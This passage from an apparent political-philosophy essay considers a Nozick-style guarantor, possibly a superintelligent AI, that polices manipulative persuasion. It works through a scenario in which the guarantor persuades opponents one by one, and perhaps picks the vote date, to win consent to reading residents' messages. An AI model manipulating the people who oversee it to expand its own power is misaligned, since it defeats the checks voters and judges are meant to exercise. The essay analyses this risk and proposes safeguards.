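Some of these rules require the guarantor to know far more about people than other rules do. It can enforce refusals, speed limits and waiting periods without reading anyone's conversations. To enforce a ban on manipulative methods, it would have to read at least some of the conversations in which people discuss their faith, their marriages and whether to leave home. If residents knew this, some would stop having such conversations, including people who were about to ask for help. The guarantor could reduce the damage by having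 recruiters store sealed transcripts, which it would open only if the person they spoke to complained.

The authority would also need a theory of good reasoning. The Commission describes legitimate persuasion as transparent and respectful of autonomy, and allows it to appeal to emotions as well as reason. That may be clear enough for advertisements, but communities disagree about what counts as a reason. Some would consider "Your grandmother would have wanted you to stay" a serious moral argument, while others would consider it emotional blackmail.

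A guarantor able to police superhuman persuasion would probably also be the world's best persuader. To recognise a message that would win over most of the 10,000 residents, it would need a very good model of how they think, and it could use the same model to write such a message itself. A weaker guarantor would be less dangerous but might miss what the strongest recruiters were doing.

The guarantor could use its ability to persuade to win consent to its own power. If 6,000 of the 10,000 residents opposed giving it the right to read their messages, it could talk to each of them before a vote. In the experiments, current AI models persuaded 48% of people who initially opposed a policy to support it. At that rate, even a guarantor no more persuasive than those models would win over 2,880 opponents, and the proposal would pass with 69% support. People may resist more when their own privacy is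 at stake. Most of the effect would also fade if the vote took place months later, but the guarantor might be able to choose the date.

Nozick relies on the usual checks and balances to control the authority. These mostly assume that legislators, judges and voters can hear the authority's case and still reject it. If the authority is a superintelligent AI, these people may need protection from its arguments before they can supervise it.

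As a precaution, the rules on recruiters could apply more strictly to the guarantor than to anyone else. The guarantor could publish the same short explanation of each ruling for everyone and have no private conversations about its own powers. Communities could have several months to argue against its proposals before any vote, with help from AI advisers that the guarantor neither built nor chose.

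These limits would make the guarantor worse at its job in some ways. A frightened girl who asks whether she can really leave needs patient answers to her own questions, and a published paragraph may not be enough. Human officials could talk to her instead, as long as the guarantor didn't script what they said.
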